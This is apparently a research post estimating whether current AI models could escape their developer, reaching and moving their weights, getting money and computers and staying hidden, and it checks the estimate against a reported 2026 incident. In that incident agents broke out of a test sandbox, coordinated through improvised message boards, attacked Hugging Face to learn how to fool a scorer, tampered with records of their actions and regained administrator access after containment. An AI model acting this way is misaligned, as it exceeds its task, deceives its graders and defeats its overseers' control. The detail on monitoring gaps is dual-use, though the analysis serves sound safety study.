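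The remaining categories cover parts of an escape. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating is relevant to whether a model could get access to its own weights. None of the three categories covers earning money, renting computers or avoiding a takedown, so a model could become much better at those without its ratings changing.

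There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold. Self-copying does no damage on its own, and a model that can't do much harm inside the developer probably can't do much elsewhere. A company may also prefer to tie safeguards to the harms it fears most. But Claude models were improving fast in Air and colleagues' copying experiment just before the 2026 change, and it is hard to see why a capability should get less attention as it grows. The case is also weaker for a model already rated High in two dangerous categories, since escape would put those abilities beyond the developer's control.

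### How benchmarks compare with real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a scoring program.

The November update added some work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has much to do with escaping, but an escaped copy would also face many questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a client is becoming suspicious.

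Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's general capability index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

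Some of the weaknesses Hong found would be worse for an AI working alone. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An editor at Epoch can send the work back, but if an escaped copy overrated its own recovery system, the error would only show up when a machine failed.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures for the agents that OpenAI's researchers use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The last figure is evidence that an AI would have trouble getting its developer's inference software working on unfamiliar machines.

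Earlier data from the company suggest the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so many of those tasks would probably have taken a person about as long as a 10- or 40-hour step. Some interventions may have been trivial, such as answering a question, but an escaped copy might have nobody to ask.

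### How large is the gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's scale, then compared these with the 80% horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

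In his other comparison, Naam puts the benchmark horizon of the best models in September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 26.7 hours looks too high as an 80% horizon. If we instead use the 4 to 10 hours suggested above for GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark horizon is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is in line with Naam's figures for matched models.

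A factor of that size would change the whole comparison. Naam's addendum responds to three objections: that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the reconstruction, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. I think the third is the most important. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks on researchers' lists, an AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short. The escape estimate already counts impossible steps separately, so it would be wrong to count them again through a shorter horizon.

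Part of the gap could also arise because the figures count different people's hours. If OpenAI's researchers judged how long a task would take them, their figures are for insiders, who already know the work. Outsiders would take longer, and even a factor of five, the low end of what METR found for small fixes, would remove much of the gap.

### Reasons the scores could understate AI

Testers limit how much text a model can process on each task, which lowers the scores. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit increased from two million to ten million tokens. AISI sets its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI says that without the limit, success rates on its narrow tasks are too high to calculate a horizon.

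Extra tokens didn't always help this much. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from tokens beyond the first five million, although METR allowed it 32 million. Newer models seem to make better use of long runs. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks they would probably still improve with more.

Scaffolding can also make a model seem less capable than it is. METR's preliminary estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold. An escaping model might have better or worse scaffolding than METR's, depending on what it could take from the developer.

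The model in the reference case may also be newer than any that outsiders have measured. METR allows that a developer may be using similarly capable models internally before it releases one. On the current trend, a two-month lead would make the time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

Working several times faster than a person doesn't make an agent more likely to finish a hard task, but it reduces the time the agent is exposed while doing it. Extra copies of the agent can try several sellers at once, but they help least with long tasks that can't be divided.

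### What these horizons imply for the whole operation

The table applies METR's curve, with the slope fitted to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to the central estimates, in hours, for the six steps. The third column assumes the AI tries each step once, and the fourth assumes it can retry the money, computers and installation steps until they succeed.

| 50% horizon | Where it comes from | All six steps, no retries | With retries |
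|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | OpenAI's internal tasks | About 1 in 500,000 | 0.15% |
| 12 hours | The same, multiplied by five for insider's hours | 0.1% | 3% |
| 20 hours | METR's judgement of November 2025 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 40 hours | METR's November 2026 update | 3% | 17% |
| 167 hours | One working month | 25% | 51% |

The 2.3 hours comes from converting the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. These percentages reflect only how well the AI does the work. Multiplying the 17% by the central estimate of a 25% chance that nobody finds and stops the copy gives about 4%.

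So two defensible readings of the same year's evidence differ by a factor of more than 100, even with retries. I think the 12- and 40-hour rows are more likely to be near the truth than the first row, because the first probably mixes in insider's hours and impossible tasks. If so, the chance that a current model could do all the work, if it tried and could retry the forgiving steps, would be between a few percent and a little under 20%. This is a rough guess that treats the six steps as equally suited to AI, which they aren't.

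### Which steps are within measured ability

The hours in this table are the central estimates, and the third column gives the curve's prediction for one try by an AI with a 40-hour horizon.

| Step | Expert hours | Predicted success | Closest direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | 40 | 50% | GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened range in all 12 runs, with nobody responding to alarms |
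| Move them out | 10 | 76% | Near-perfect scores on AISI's six longest cyber tasks |
| Obtain money | 60 | 42% | 41.3% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Obtain computers | 10 | 76% | Good 2025 scores at renting machines, none at an identity check |
| Get the copy running | 40 | 50% | 81% success at copying a much smaller model; 25% on complex inference code |
| Keep it running undetected | 50 | 45% | No test resembling a 90-day search |

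The AI could probably get the copy running, because this is software work and the AI can check whether each part succeeded and try again if it didn't. OpenAI's low score on inference code suggests that getting a private model running could still take many attempts.

Reaching the weights is within the measured abilities of AI agents if nobody is watching. The hardened range would plausibly have taken a person weeks, so the 50% estimate looks too low for the break-in. The estimate may be too high if the developer investigates alarms, because GPT-6 Astra did worse on evasion.

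The transfer is short enough for current models, but they haven't shown that they can do it reliably enough. Although a 76% chance of success is good for a 10-hour task, it is poor for a step that the AI can attempt only once.

A time horizon measured on software tasks may be misleading for acquiring money and computers, because opening accounts means working with websites. METR found that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times longer on software than on visual computer use. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour software horizon would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of visual computer use, but the ratio comes from older models and has probably shrunk. METR also notes that in a test built from paid freelance coding jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether the model would succeed, which is odd if harder work pays more. Models can clearly do a good deal of paid work, but this doesn't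 show whether they can find clients and keep an account in good standing for three months. Retrying helps only until a seller or platform stops dealing with them.

Staying undetected is the part of the escape furthest from anything researchers have measured. The 45% in the table covers only the 50 hours of upkeep, and no time horizon has been measured on tasks where an opponent is trying to make the AI fail.

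## Checking the estimate against the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have each described in detail how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Some of what the agents did overlaps with the six steps, although they were not trying to escape. They did it against real companies whose staff could respond, so we can use the breach to check parts of the estimate that benchmarks don't cover.

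### From the first signs to containment

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to break into the internal service that supplied agents with software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The attempt failed, but agents soon discovered that they could use the service to leave notes for one another.

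| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first note, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover and takes the service offline |
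| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents extract internal data from Hugging Face, then run commands on its machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and contains them |

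OpenAI's containment on 5 July was only partial. It rebuilt the package service and blocked the route the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours later, after at most about a day of renewed testing.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its agents had stolen and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

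### How large the attack was

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

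Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Of these, 44% took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, and within 13 hours of their first command they had administrator control across several clusters of machines.

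The attack continued for more than two days despite thousands of failures. The estimate assumes that some steps on the way to the weights allow only one attempt, so a failure there would end the operation. This may be too pessimistic about the AI's chances if a company's alarms don't lead to quick action.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each task requires a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Hugging Face concluded that they had broken in to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task within four hours. But they believed that the scorer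 would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and the solutions or records for about 30%. These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, classified the transcripts, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

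The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained their answers, so they could have submitted those answers on the first day and received full marks.

### Which of the six steps the agents carried out

| Step | Outcome | Closest thing the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | No reported attempt | Took administrator control of clusters at Hugging Face and, on 19 July, at OpenAI |
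| Move them out | No reported attempt | Copied private files, the largest reported one being 731 megabytes |
| Obtain money | Never arose | Nothing |
| Obtain computers | Partly achieved | Ran programs on other people's machines |
| Get the copy running | Never arose | Nothing |
| Keep it running undetected | Partly achieved, but only for access | Kept or regained access to some systems for days |

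OpenAI's report mentions no copying of weights and no attempt to raise money, though it doesn't rule out either. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with hacking tests. The agents apparently did not seek out the many models it hosts. After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, possibly just as a precaution.

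The largest reported file was about 1/2,700 the size of the reference model, so the breach provides little evidence about whether agents could move 2 terabytes without anyone noticing the traffic.

The agents got computers without paying for them. They took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. But they had trouble with ordinary sign-ups, as models did in RepliBench. Agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI told the investigators it hadn't seen any attempt succeed. The agents instead used credentials that other people had accidentally published.

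An escaping AI could do the same and skip much of the 60 hours estimated for obtaining money, but the access would probably not last. Hugging Face and Modal had shut the agents out by 13 July, and an account holder would probably notice a sudden $2,100 a day in chip rental charges. Stolen accounts therefore look much more useful for running a copy for one day than for 90 days.

The agents did try to keep their access. OpenAI's staff later deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service.

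The models ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, so no copy had escaped, and the attack depended on OpenAI continuing to run them. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. This was more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed the agents that stopped, but don't know what it was. An escaped copy wouldn't have been vulnerable to an accident of that kind at the developer.

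OpenAI's clean-up also suggests that finding every copy of a model can be hard. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family. Six days later, they found another version still running, with little traffic, on the company's own systems.

### How long a human team would have needed

No expert has published an estimate of the human hours this attack would have taken, but Hugging Face wrote that AI agents let an attacker test far more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

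The agents' elapsed times come from OpenAI's event log. The human hours are estimates for skilled professionals, with low, central and high values:

| Stage | Agents' elapsed time | Human hours (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Get from the test environment to the internet | About a day at most | 20 / 80 / 300 |
| Get from the internet to running commands at Hugging Face | 88 hours | 20 / 80 / 300 |
| Get from the first command to administrator control | Under 13 hours | 10 / 40 / 120 |
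| **Total** | About 5 days | 50 / 200 / 720 |

The central estimate for each of the first two stages is two working weeks to find and use flaws that nobody had reported. For the third stage it is 40 hours, double AISI's figure for its best-known practice network, because Hugging Face's was a real network with no planted route. As a rough check, 17,600 actions at a minute each would take 293 hours, though a skilled person would skip many of the attempts that failed.

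Five people could do 200 hours of work in one working week if the work could be divided perfectly. But the stages have to happen in order, so two or three weeks is more realistic. On that estimate, hundreds of agents working day and night were only about three to four times as fast as a small human team. This fits the idea that the critical path limits how much extra workers can speed up the job.

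The agents in the table also had a head start. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using the message board and getting online, so the model may have learned to look for such opportunities. The first stage might have taken much longer for a newcomer to the environment.

The events of 19 July are closer to the reference case because the target was OpenAI itself. Within a day, agents that started in a sandbox gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Compared with that, the central estimate of 40 hours to reach the weights looks reasonable, perhaps a little high. But the agents benefited from what earlier agents had left behind, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they could have reached any weights from that cluster.

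### How long detection took

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. A team saw agents getting online around 26 May, eight weeks before containment. The alert on 27 June came about a day after agents took over the package service. The responders correctly traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue, and the agents kept their access for another eight days.

An estimator should therefore estimate the chance of an alert separately from the chance that somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, an AI succeeds on 50% of its tries. Suppose that another 40% fail and trigger an alert. If every alert ends the operation, the AI eventually succeeds in 56% of cases. If staff act on only one alert in four, 10% of tries end the operation, and the AI eventually succeeds in 83% of cases.

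Later incidents allow a rough comparison of delays:

| Incident | From start to first alert | From alert to action |
|---|---|---|
| Agents control OpenAI's package service, June | About a day | 8 days |
| OpenAI's agents regain internet access, July | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours |
| AISI's test agents act against outsiders, late July | Up to 3 days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI's agent in training gets online, September | 15 minutes | Just over 2 hours |

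The 11.5 days may make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, not their internet access or the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI learned of its role a week after the breach.

Hugging Face was faster, cutting the agents off after they had been extracting its internal data for about 58 hours. Several of its security tools produced signals during that time, but nobody connected them, and much of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted analysis eventually flagged the compromise, and that a serious alert will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

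A copy that pays for its machines has no obvious victim like Hugging Face to raise the alarm, so the developer's delay is more relevant to the reference case. In 11.5 days, a connection of 100 megabits a second could carry the 2-terabyte model six times over. It could carry an eighth of the model in just the 5.5 hours after the alert.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that claim with hindsight, and an alert a little over a day before the breach would still have come about two days after the agents got online. The September result is better evidence of improvement, though it is only one incident.

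AISI's incident also resembled the one at OpenAI in another way. Wijk and colleagues note that agents in incidents involving other companies have also improvised message boards. An estimate may therefore be wrong if it rules out help between agents in separate sandboxes, even where the developer intended to isolate them.

### How far the comparison holds

OpenAI was testing the models' maximum hacking ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding that product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. These additions affect whether an agent would attempt an escape but not how many hours the work would take, and an AI determined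 to escape might ignore the instructions.

The agents' ability to share findings matters more for the estimate. Unlike the agents in METR's tests, an agent on the message board could read about hundreds of failed attempts and try something new. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Sharing findings could make repeated attempts more useful than GPT-5's pattern of always failing the same tasks suggests.

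But working in large numbers also exposed the agents. Their heavy use of the package service caused the outage in early July, which led OpenAI to discover the takeover it had missed a week before. A smaller group might have kept its access for longer.

The third difference is that the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents earned no money and installed no copy of themselves, but given their goal, this is no evidence that they couldn't have.

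Their goal also affected how they hid. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests, but they were trying to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, so OpenAI's 11.5-day delay occurred while the agents were making little effort to hide from its staff. An AI that wanted to escape would presumably try harder to hide, which could lengthen a developer's delay.

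A developer also shouldn't count on other agents to report an escape. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.
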